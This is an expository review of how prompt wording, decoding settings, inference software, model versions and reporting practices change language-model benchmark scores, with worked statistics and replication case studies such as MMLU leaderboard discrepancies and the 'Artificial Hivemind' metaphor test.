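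Rewordings by people have a similar effect. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that can look up documents before they answer. Accuracy fell on questions that people had rewritten and on questions with spelling errors, and the drop was large compared with the variation over three runs. The models were again modest (Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ 32B). The wording may also change which documents these systems find.

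The best evidence of stability comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). Models answered 20 factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, with and without irrelevant cues, one of which was that the user hoped the answer was yes. Every frontier model kept to a single position on at least 17 questions, and half of these models did so on all 20. But these facts are well known, and a cue is unlikely to change an answer that a model gives with near certainty. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, for which a model may give two answers nearly equal probability.

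### How the high and low estimates fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and is always right on 600 and always wrong on 250. On the other 150, it has an even chance of being right, independently for each wording. Its expected score is 67.5% for every wording, but the model can look steady or fragile depending on the measure.

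| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical distance of one wording's score from the average | 0.6 points |
| Questions with different marks under two wordings | 7.5% |
| Right answers lost with one new wording | 5.6% |
| Right answers lost with at least one of five new wordings | 10.8% |
| Right under all of eight wordings | 60.1% |
| Right under at least one of eight | 74.9% |

A study that reports total scores, as Epoch AI does, would find almost no effect of wording here, while one that counts lost answers, as Yu and colleagues do, would find a clear weakness. The gap of about 15 points between the last two rows would suggest an even larger weakness, and testing more wordings can only widen it. Both findings would be correct because total accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, as in the earlier example with four questions.

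The measure in the last two rows explains the most alarming figure from 2026. *The Wording Effect* tested eight models on three benchmarks and found an average gap of 74.7 points between the share of questions right under every wording and the share right under at least one. Phi-4, with its reported 93.4% on GSM8K, was right under every wording on less than 40% of the questions. If each wording had an independent 93.4% chance of success, 14 wordings would be enough to produce that result:

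0.934¹⁴ = 38%

Real mistakes cluster, so it would take more than 14, but a model can still score high under each wording separately and low when a question counts only if the model answers it correctly under every wording.

The same study shows why rewording can seem to hurt strong models more. On a set of hard maths problems, Mistral 7B's wrong answers became right at a rate of 37.6%, while its right answers became wrong at a rate of 9.0%. A model that already gets 93% right has few wrong answers that rewording could correct and many right ones that it could change to wrong.

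The imaginary model is also based on the assumption that wording affects each question independently. That assumption fails when every question contains the same kind of noise or when a tester rewords an instruction that all the questions share.

### Paraphrases, typing noise and new instructions

For the most part, true paraphrases have little effect on better models' total scores, but they still change some individual answers. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point on average, and in Faghih and colleagues' tests of free-form answers, only models with nearly equal scores changed rank. The main exception is GPT-5's loss in *Brittlebench*, which is weak evidence because its interval is wide. Stronger models' answers flip less often, but a single rewording still turned some of GPT-5's right answers wrong, and these studies give no evidence that flips on obscure facts have disappeared.

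Typing noise damages the question and adds nothing that could help the model. All eight models in *Brittlebench*'s main results lost between 6 and 10 points under its heaviest noise. Size and general ability gave little protection. An occasional typo probably lowers a recent model's score much less, at least when the rest of the question makes the meaning clear. A short factual question may lack that context, and a typo in its only name could point to a different person. A multiple-choice test would not reveal this problem, because the options help to identify the subject.

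There is no reason to expect better models to stop responding to *changed instructions*. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that sensitivity depends jointly on the model, the dataset, the type of question and the kind of edit. A model unaffected by a misplaced comma may therefore still respond strongly to a new request, and it should if the request changes the task. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may change its answers more when a tester adds a line such as one telling it to guess. If two testers treat that line as a minor detail of the template, they will publish scores that can't be compared.

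## Default settings and what happens when a test is run again

Two testers can send a model the same words, mark the answers the same way and still get different scores, because the result also depends on the model's settings, the software and hardware that run it, and chance.

### Why evaluators keep the defaults

Temperature, the length cap, reasoning effort, top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty all have default values. Top-p and top-k limit the choice of next token to the most probable candidates, and the repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

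Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, kept the default settings for all 12 models they tested. They gave three reasons: the same temperature affects different models differently, so setting one value for all of them only looks fair; providers have optimised their defaults; and the defaults are closest to what people use. Keeping the defaults also stops a tester from tuning the settings to favour one model.

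The second reason is the weakest, because a default may give up some performance to save time and tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises starting GPT-6.1 Terra at its default effort, "medium", and raising it if the improvement is worth the extra time and tokens.

Testers can't choose the temperature for some leading models. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. The same rule applies to token probabilities, so testers can't score these two models by comparing the probabilities of listed options. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. Developers also can't write the start of Claude Fable 5.2's reply, which Anthropic once did for Claude 2.1.

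"Default settings" can mean different things for different models. The default effort is "high" for Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two companies' scales have no common unit. For an open model, the defaults also depend on the program that runs it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the default values that different programs give one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

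| Program | Temperature | Repetition penalty | Length cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 0.8 | 1.1 | None |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 (no penalty) | 16 tokens |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 0.6 | 1.0 (no penalty) | 20 tokens |

With a cap of 16 tokens, an answer that begins by restating the question may stop before it reaches the name.

### Chance in the choice of words

The most familiar reason for different answers is sampling. If *z*ᵢ is the score a model gives to token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is:

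P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the program takes the most probable token instead. Some providers also let testers fix a seed, the number that starts the random draws. A fixed seed repeats the draws but doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the probabilities may change slightly from run to run.

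### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the same prompt can produce different answers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore change because other people are using the model at the same time. The lab also repeated a typical calculation 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against an older explanation that answers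 vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". If a SimpleQA question had asked for the borough, those eight answers would probably have counted as not attempted.

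A model has few chances to reach such a tie in an answer of two or three words, but a reasoning model has many more because it may write thousands of tokens before answering.

Forcing the additions into a fixed order made all 1,000 answers identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that current systems still don't give reproducible answers in practice. It proposes a lower-overhead method that fixes the batch size and protects only the requests that need it.

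Hardware also affects results. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), token probabilities generally varied more with four graphics processors than with two. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 largely eliminated the variation.

Estimates of how much scores change between runs differ widely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making models deterministic, cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Other tests have found changes of a point or less.

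### The program that runs the model

Two programs can load the same model and still produce different answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular programs with a reference, Hugging Face Transformers, keeping the hardware, temperature (zero) and batch size (one) the same. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst program.

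| Model | GSM8K (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | SimpleQA Verified (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The two largest gaps came mostly from hidden defaults in Ollama. It added a special token to the start of the prompt even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing that token raised DeepSeek's maths score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. The penalty may have lowered the score so much because working through a maths problem means repeating the same numbers and symbols.

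Testers can correct these defaults once they know about them. The remaining differences come from rounding and from how each program breaks ties. Pape and colleagues found no single cause that consistently raised or lowered scores. On GPQA Diamond, seven changed answers can move the score by 3.5 points.

Scores for short factual answers varied much less, although some models scored so low that they had little room to vary. Llama 3.1 8B's F-score ranged only from 1.8 to 2.6. In most programs, all twelve repeats gave identical maths and science scores, while the SimpleQA scores still moved by one or two tenths of a point, probably because of the model grader.

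Masoudian and colleagues found larger effects on TriviaQA. They tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four alternative programs at four combinations of settings. Changing the program altered the marks on more than 5% of questions in 15 of the 16 cases for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and in none for Gemma 3 1B. They marked the answers by exact matching, so differences in format or length could count as errors, which a model grader might have avoided. Across all their tests, the variance between programs at temperature zero was about 39% of the variance at default settings.

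In the study by Pape and colleagues, changing the program seldom changed the ranking of the five models. Their order matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. The exception involved two models only 2.5 points apart.

### Changes of version

A company may update a model without changing the name most people use for it. In OpenAI's own results, the scores of three dated versions of GPT-4o differed little on SimpleQA (39.0, 40.1 and 38.8) but more on GPQA (49.9, 53.1 and 46.0). A tester who recorded only "GPT-4o" could not tell which scores to expect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an undated name as the model's default version, so a tester could not detect an update from the name alone.

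The same version can also behave differently on different services. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) ran a 100-question test on GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times each through Microsoft's and OpenAI's services. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0% respectively, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.013). Blackwell and colleagues note that the two services use different message formats, and that some services can update a model automatically.

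Defaults can change with the model. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers can turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5 at most effort levels, but they can't turn it off at all in Claude Fable 5. A tester who measured Opus 5 without reasoning therefore couldn't repeat the test on Fable 5 under the same conditions.

### Reasoning effort as a setting

Reasoning effort has partly replaced temperature as the setting that matters, because it is often the main one a tester can still change. OpenAI's 2025 results, from models that are now old, show how much its effect depends on the test.

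| Model and test | Low | Default | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPQA | 78.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini, GPQA | 73.6 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| o3-mini, GPQA | 67.6 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| o3, SimpleQA | 49.4 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini, SimpleQA | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

On GPQA, all three models scored higher with each increase in effort, which is unlikely to be chance. Effort could also change the ranking. At their defaults, o4-mini led o3-mini by 2.7 points, but o3-mini at high effort beat o4-mini at low effort by 3.6. On SimpleQA, no score changed by more than a point. The small drop for o3 at high effort could easily be chance, since a single o3 score there has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

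Harder knowledge tests may behave more like GPQA. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) gave six models far more compute than usual on several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, with the multiple-choice items removed. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit of 64,000 tokens, and newer models generally scored higher with large budgets. The models could also submit many answers to each question, so the gains don't come from longer reasoning alone. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of compute budgets. For short factual questions, testing the default and one other effort level would probably be enough to show whether the setting matters.

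### Separating chance from wording

Haase and colleagues ran every combination of 12 models and 10 prompts 100 times to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. The task was to think of uses for a plastic bottle, and an automatic system rated the originality of each idea. Haase and colleagues divided the variation in the scores among four sources.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
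|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance (same model, same prompt) | 10.6% | 33.7% |

One run per combination would not have been enough to separate the last two rows. For originality, the interaction would have looked almost twice as large as it was.

The 36.4% is a poor guide to the effect of paraphrasing because five of the ten prompts used strategies, such as a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas, that change what the model should produce. The study also covers only one task and one object, and answers to a question with a single right answer should vary less by chance. The default settings are not entirely clear either, because Haase and colleagues ran the open models through Ollama, which adds its own defaults.

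In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, which have right answers. They asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The answers varied even with the temperature set to zero. With the standard prompt, the share of questions GPT-4o passed was 17.7 percentage points lower when it had to be right all 100 times than when it had to be right at least 51 times. Under the stricter requirement, it did not do significantly better than guessing.

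Two of the prompts began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". Over the whole test, GPT-4o did about equally well with both. On individual questions, however, its success rate with the polite version was as much as 61 points higher or 63 points lower.

If the runs were independent, the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points. Among 198 such differences, chance alone would probably produce one of around 20 points. Meincke and colleagues list differences starting at 22 points, and chance could explain some of the smaller ones but not the largest.

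### The argument over temperature zero

Blackwell and colleagues prefer temperature zero unless the purpose is to test creativity or the defaults themselves. They tested six models on two sets of questions about compass directions, first at the default settings and then at temperature zero with a fixed seed where possible. The second set-up never needed more repeats than the first to give a stable average, and three were usually enough. But only the small Llama 3 model, which ran on a single local computer, always gave identical results with a fixed seed.

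The change of settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger set of questions from 55% to 59%. If users get the default temperature, the 59% doesn't measure the performance they see, however repeatable it is.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a test consists of true-or-false questions, and at a temperature of 1 the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance of a single mark then has two parts:

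1/12 (differences between questions) + 1/6 (chance) = 1/4

At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance of doing so at temperature 1 is above 50%, and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the variance from random sampling but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Repeating the test reduces the sampling variance at temperature 1 but doesn't help at temperature zero.

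The average score can change too. If the model's chances of getting each question right are spread evenly from one third to 100%, its expected score is 67% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the expected score is 75%, because the model always gets the same three quarters of the questions right.

This effect may also explain some of the Wharton results. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 52% with "Please" and 48% with "I order". At a temperature of 1, the success rates would differ by only four points. At a temperature of 0, the model would always be right with "Please" and always wrong with "I order", apart from rounding differences. The 61-point swing may therefore exaggerate how much politeness matters to someone using the default temperature.

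Temperature zero is still useful for finding the cause of a difference. It helped Pape and colleagues trace a change in score to one extra token. But they acknowledge that it can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, which is another reason not to use it to measure ordinary performance.

### Repeated runs with a confidence interval

The alternative is to keep the default temperature, run the test several times and report the uncertainty. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It always gets 300 right and 500 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. Its expected score is 40%. With five runs, the calculation goes as follows:

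1. Average the five marks for each question, so that each question has one score between 0 and 1.
2. Find the variance of those scores. Here the differences between questions contribute 0.19 and chance contributes 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, for a total of 0.20.
3. Divide by the number of questions and take the square root to get the standard error: √(0.20 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.
4. Multiply by 1.96 to get the margin for a 95% confidence interval: 40% ± 2.8 points.

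A single run would have given a margin of 3.0 points, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 2.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Treating the 5,000 answers as 5,000 separate questions would understate the margin at 1.4 points, because five answers to one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a small software library, calculates such intervals from a table of marks for each question. When its developers applied it to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

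A comparison can be more precise if both models answer the same questions. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, the gap between them has a standard error of 2.0 points when their scores on individual questions are uncorrelated, but only 1.4 points when the correlation is 0.5. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question.

The confidence interval covers how the model might do on other questions of the same kind. Someone repeating the test with the same questions needs a prediction interval, which Blackwell and colleagues use. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *n* the number of runs so far and *n*′ the number in the repeat, the margin is:

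*t* × *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)

In the example, *s* is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points. For five runs, the multiplier *t* is 2.78, so the average of five new runs should fall within about 1.2 points of the first average. A larger gap would suggest a cause other than chance.

More runs can't remove an error that is the same in every run. If Ollama's repetition penalty lowers a model's score, it does so in all five runs, and the average will look precise but still be too low.

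## When comparing models and repeating a study call for different choices

Repeated runs and error bars describe how well a model does now, but they don't ensure that anyone can repeat the test next year, when the company may have changed the model's defaults or withdrawn it. Some choices make today's models easier to compare fairly but the study harder to repeat, and others do the reverse.

### Three ways to repeat a study

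Researchers disagree about what to call a successful repeat. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, while others give them opposite meanings. In the most common convention, reproducing a study means recomputing its results from the original data and code, and replicating it means collecting new data. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) adopted these meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, used the opposite meanings until it swapped the terms (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 means that another team used the authors' materials, while a later one means that the team built its own.

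A language-model test fits neither convention neatly, because sending the old prompts to the old model uses the original materials but produces new data. It helps to separate three activities:

- *Rerunning the same files.* Someone recomputes the score from the saved answers and the scoring code. With rule-based scoring, the result should match exactly.
- *Repeating the published method.* Someone sends the same prompts to the same model with the same settings and marks the new answers. The result should match within its stated error, which is what makes it replicable.
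- *Reaching the same conclusion with a new wording.* Someone asks the same research question with different prompts. The scores may change, but the conclusion should hold.

### Why the two aims conflict

The conflict between comparing models and repeating a study rests on four premises:

1. A fair comparison tests each model as its maker supplies it, so the tester should keep the default settings.
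2. Defaults differ between models, and companies change them.
3. Repeating a test requires the original model version and settings.
4. Comparing a new model with old scores requires the prompt that produced those scores, even if it no longer suits new models.

Because defaults change, others may be unable to repeat a study a year later if the paper says only "default settings". Recording the values partly solves this. If a model's default temperature was 0.8 during the test, a later tester can set it to 0.8. But this doesn't work for models that don't let testers choose a temperature. Setting the temperature to zero for all the other models makes repeated results more consistent, but it would penalise any model that works badly at zero, a setting its users may never choose.

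Changing the prompt creates a different problem. Suppose a tester replaces an old prompt after the company has withdrawn the old model.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | Unknown |
| New model | 52% | 60% |

With the old prompt, the new model scores 12 points higher than the old model. The new model's 60% with the new prompt is 20 points above the old model's 40% with the old prompt, but some of that gap may come from the prompt. If the old model would have scored 45% with the new prompt, the models differ by 15 points with that prompt, and if it would have scored 58%, they differ by only 2.

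Running both prompts for a while on every model still available would show how much the change affects their scores. But the tester can't safely apply the same correction to a withdrawn model, because the effect can differ between models. For example, Epoch AI's instruction to guess could barely increase the number of questions Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined most of them, so its score could change far more.

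### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than it had in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. The company, which ran the leaderboard, tested eight models with three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the version of lm-eval that the leaderboard used. The table shows five of the models.

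| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trailed it by 3.9 with lm-eval. Across all eight models, the rank correlation with the original code was 0.93 for HELM and 0.79 for lm-eval.

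All three programs used the same questions and put five examples in the prompt. The wording differed only slightly; for instance, lm-eval left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more. The original code picked the most probable of the four letters. HELM gave credit only if the right letter was the most probable next token in the model's whole vocabulary. lm-eval compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Since scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, lm-eval's use of the full answer text is the most likely cause of the gap, although the test didn't vary wording and scoring separately.

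Each program tested every model the same way, and Hugging Face published the exact code versions, so others could repeat any of the three rankings. But which model ranked first depended on the program. Hugging Face pointed out that a researcher who perfectly recreated LLaMA-65B and compared its lm-eval score of 48.8% with the published figure of nearly 64% would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

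Volunteers then changed lm-eval to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models, which it could do because it still had them. If a company had withdrawn one, that model's old score would not have been comparable with the others' new scores.

### Old prompts on new models

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and put malware there. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models released in 2023 and 2024 recommended nonexistent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same 39,969 prompts, word for word, to five newer models so that the results would be directly comparable.

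The models kept their default settings, except that GPT-5.4-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort to save money. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Of the package names it mentioned, 5.0% were invented, the highest rate of the five models. But it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented name (2.2%), because a refusal contains no package names. Churilov didn't test other effort levels, so it is unclear how much the cheaper setting affected either figure.

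In November 2026, Churilov replaced the scoring in earlier versions of the paper. The old program checked names against outdated lists and treated some correct lines of code as invented packages. The new one checks the registries themselves. These are the percentages of package mentions that each program counted as invented:

| Model | Earlier scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
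| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.1% | 5.0% |

Spracklen and colleagues reported an average of 5.2% for commercial models. Four of the five newer models are above that with the earlier scoring, and all five are below it with the corrected scoring. The 2024 figure has not had the same correction, though it probably includes some of the same errors, because Churilov took the method of finding package names from that study. The earlier scoring doesn't allow an exact comparison either, because its lists were more out of date for the newer models. Using the same prompts therefore wasn't enough to make the small differences comparable. The old average for open models, 21.7%, is too high for a correction of about a fifth to explain the gap, but the new study had only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2.

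The old prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which could lower those models' rates. A set of new prompts would have tested this, but Churilov didn't include one.

Churilov had saved all 199,840 answers, so the correction, made six months after they were collected, only required rescoring them, not running the models again. The saved data also exposed mistakes in the earlier versions. Churilov had reported 127 names that all five models invented, but the data gave 139 with the old method and 104 with the new one. The records also cast doubt on which model had answered under the name "deepseek-chat". It was supposed to be DeepSeek V3.2, but the service returned the identifier of a different model, "deepseek-v4-flash", during the same period, so anyone repeating the study can't be sure which one to use.

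### A printed prompt that differed from the real one

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models behave like an "Artificial Hivemind", giving very similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models for a metaphor for time 50 times, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

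*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 15 mostly newer models. It used the prompt stated in the original paper's main text, "Write a metaphor about time". But the original team's prompt file and saved answers had "Write a metaphor *involving* time", so a reader who followed the printed method exactly would have sent the wrong prompt.

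To see whether the wording mattered, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the other wording too. By then, providers had retired two of the 15 models, leaving 13 models and 650 answers per wording. One clustering method found ten clusters with either wording. Another found 13 with "about" and 8 with "involving", though Schaeffer and colleagues consider this weak evidence. The answers from all models together were modestly more varied with "involving". Changing one word therefore didn't bring back the two clusters, but this check covered only two of the paper's five lines of evidence.

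The newer models might also have behaved differently from the older ones. Jiang and colleagues shared their saved answers from 43 open models, which helped test that explanation. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to, and an answer could have several labels.

| Comparison | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from the original team |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

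In both sets, one comparison is much more common than any of the many others. This supports the original claim that the answers are alike, but not the claim that they form two main clusters. The 43 models differ from the 25 behind the original figure, so even this analysis didn't rerun exactly the same files. Schaeffer and colleagues call their study a conceptual replication, not a direct one. To check the results for the 43 models, other researchers have to ask the original team for the models' answers.

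### Identical answers to each of two requests

In *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), three models chose 20 genes for further study from a table of 127. The table gave each gene's effect size (how much its activity differed between two kinds of tissue) and adjusted *p*-value, which measures the statistical evidence for that difference. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature zero.

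Riasat measured agreement between two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of 20 genes that share *k*:

J = *k* / (40 − *k*)

On this kind of task, each model gave the same list every time it received the same prompt, for an index of 1. The results differed greatly between two wordings of the request.

| Model | Agreement between wordings | Genes shared, out of 20 |
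|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

A researcher who repeated Gemini's test with the published prompt would have reproduced the result exactly, but one who rewrote it could have gotten almost entirely different genes.

But the two prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. The first instruction was to use both effect size and *p*-value, while the second was to rank mainly by effect size and use the *p*-value only to break ties. A model that followed both well could produce different lists, so Gemini's lists may have disagreed partly because it followed the prompts. Claude's perfect agreement isn't clearly a strength, because on a nearly identical task none of the genes it chose were in the reference list, and on another ranking task it returned 20 names per run that weren't in the table.

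Riasat ranked the genes in the reference list by adjusted *p*-value alone, although the main prompt included an instruction to consider effect size as well. Gemini matched this list perfectly, while GPT-5.2 matched only five of its 20 genes. GPT-5.2 might have scored lower because it followed the instruction more closely. Repeating the test would give the same scores and would not reveal the mismatch between the prompt and the reference list.

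### Whether full records remove the conflict

A supporter of fixed prompts can reply that testers can meet both aims by giving every model the same short prompt, keeping the default settings, and saving everything. For example, Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, used simple, standardised prompts for every model in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It also published all the raw prompts and predictions, so others can check exactly what each model received and mark the answers again.

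Biderman and colleagues call publishing prompts necessary but not sufficient, and recommend releasing the exact evaluation code too. Their lm-eval library can save each answer and its score, so others can check a result without paying to run the model again. If Jiang and colleagues had published only their paper, nobody could have discovered that the prompt printed in it was wrong.

With an open model, full records nearly remove the conflict. Another group can download the same weights, use the recorded settings, and add new prompts or more runs, though small differences in software and hardware may remain. With a closed model, other groups can do this only until the company withdraws the model. After that, they can still rescore the saved answers, but they can't test a new wording, run the model more times to reduce the error, or give it a newer benchmark.

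Providers often withdraw models quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 papers, 77.7% of which were mentions of closed commercial models. In 42% of cases, the model was already retired by the time of publication or due for retirement within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of its fifteen models disappeared from the service it used between its last measurements, on June 11, 2026, and a check on August 17. Its raw outputs survive, but nobody can rerun the study as designed on that service.

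Including an open model in a study gives later testers a result to check against. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends at least one in every study of proprietary models. If a repeat gives the same score for the open model but a different one for the proprietary model, the proprietary model or its settings have probably changed. If both scores change, the tester should look for a difference in the prompts or scoring. The open model can't replace the proprietary one, though, because the two may respond differently to the same prompt.

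*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice between open and closed models as a critical methodological decision. A comparison of commercial products has to include closed models, and its result may only need to hold while those models are on sale. A claim about how wording affects language models in general should hold for longer, so at least part of the evidence should come from models that other researchers can keep.

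If testers publish everything, companies may train later models on the questions and answers, which would inflate those models' scores. Testers can keep some questions private to detect this, but then outsiders can't repeat that part of the test.

### Comparable, repeatable and still wrong

A score can be comparable and repeatable without measuring what the tester says it measures. Construct validity is how well a test score supports the claim people want to make from it. If a test of factual knowledge mostly measures willingness to guess, repeating it with the same prompt will reproduce the mistake.

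*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, with help from 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (81.3%) used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, which can be hard for some models. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers papers only up to 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies publish outside those conferences.

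Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which directly concern prompts. They advise testers to measure how much a required format affects scores, check that the program extracts answers correctly, and include variations in wording. They also recommend that anyone who revises an existing benchmark report results on both the old and new versions. Testers could do the same when they revise a prompt.

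Whether to replace an old prompt depends partly on validity. If a new prompt would only raise every model's score a little, keeping the old one preserves years of comparisons and loses little. If the old prompt omits something that affects the marking, such as whether to guess, the old scores partly measure how each model handled the omission, so the long record is less valuable. Replacing the prompt is then worth the break in the record, and the tester should keep the old scores available under a separate name.

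### What each choice serves

A tester can combine most of the choices below. Storing outputs is useful with any of them.

| Choice | For comparing models | For repeating a study | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimal prompt | Removes differences between prompts, but may suit some models better than others | Easy to repeat exactly | The full text each model received, including any system message |
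| Sampled prompts | Reduces the advantage of models that happen to suit one wording | Shows whether the conclusion survives rewording, but takes more work to rerun | Every wording, how the tester chose them, and the score for each |
| Tuned prompts | Compares models near their best if all get the same tuning budget | Others can reuse the final prompts, but a new search may find different ones | The final prompts, the search method and budget, and which questions the tester used for tuning |
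| Default settings | Tests each model as its maker supplies it | Weak unless the tester records the values, since defaults change | The test date, the model identifier the service returned, and every known setting |
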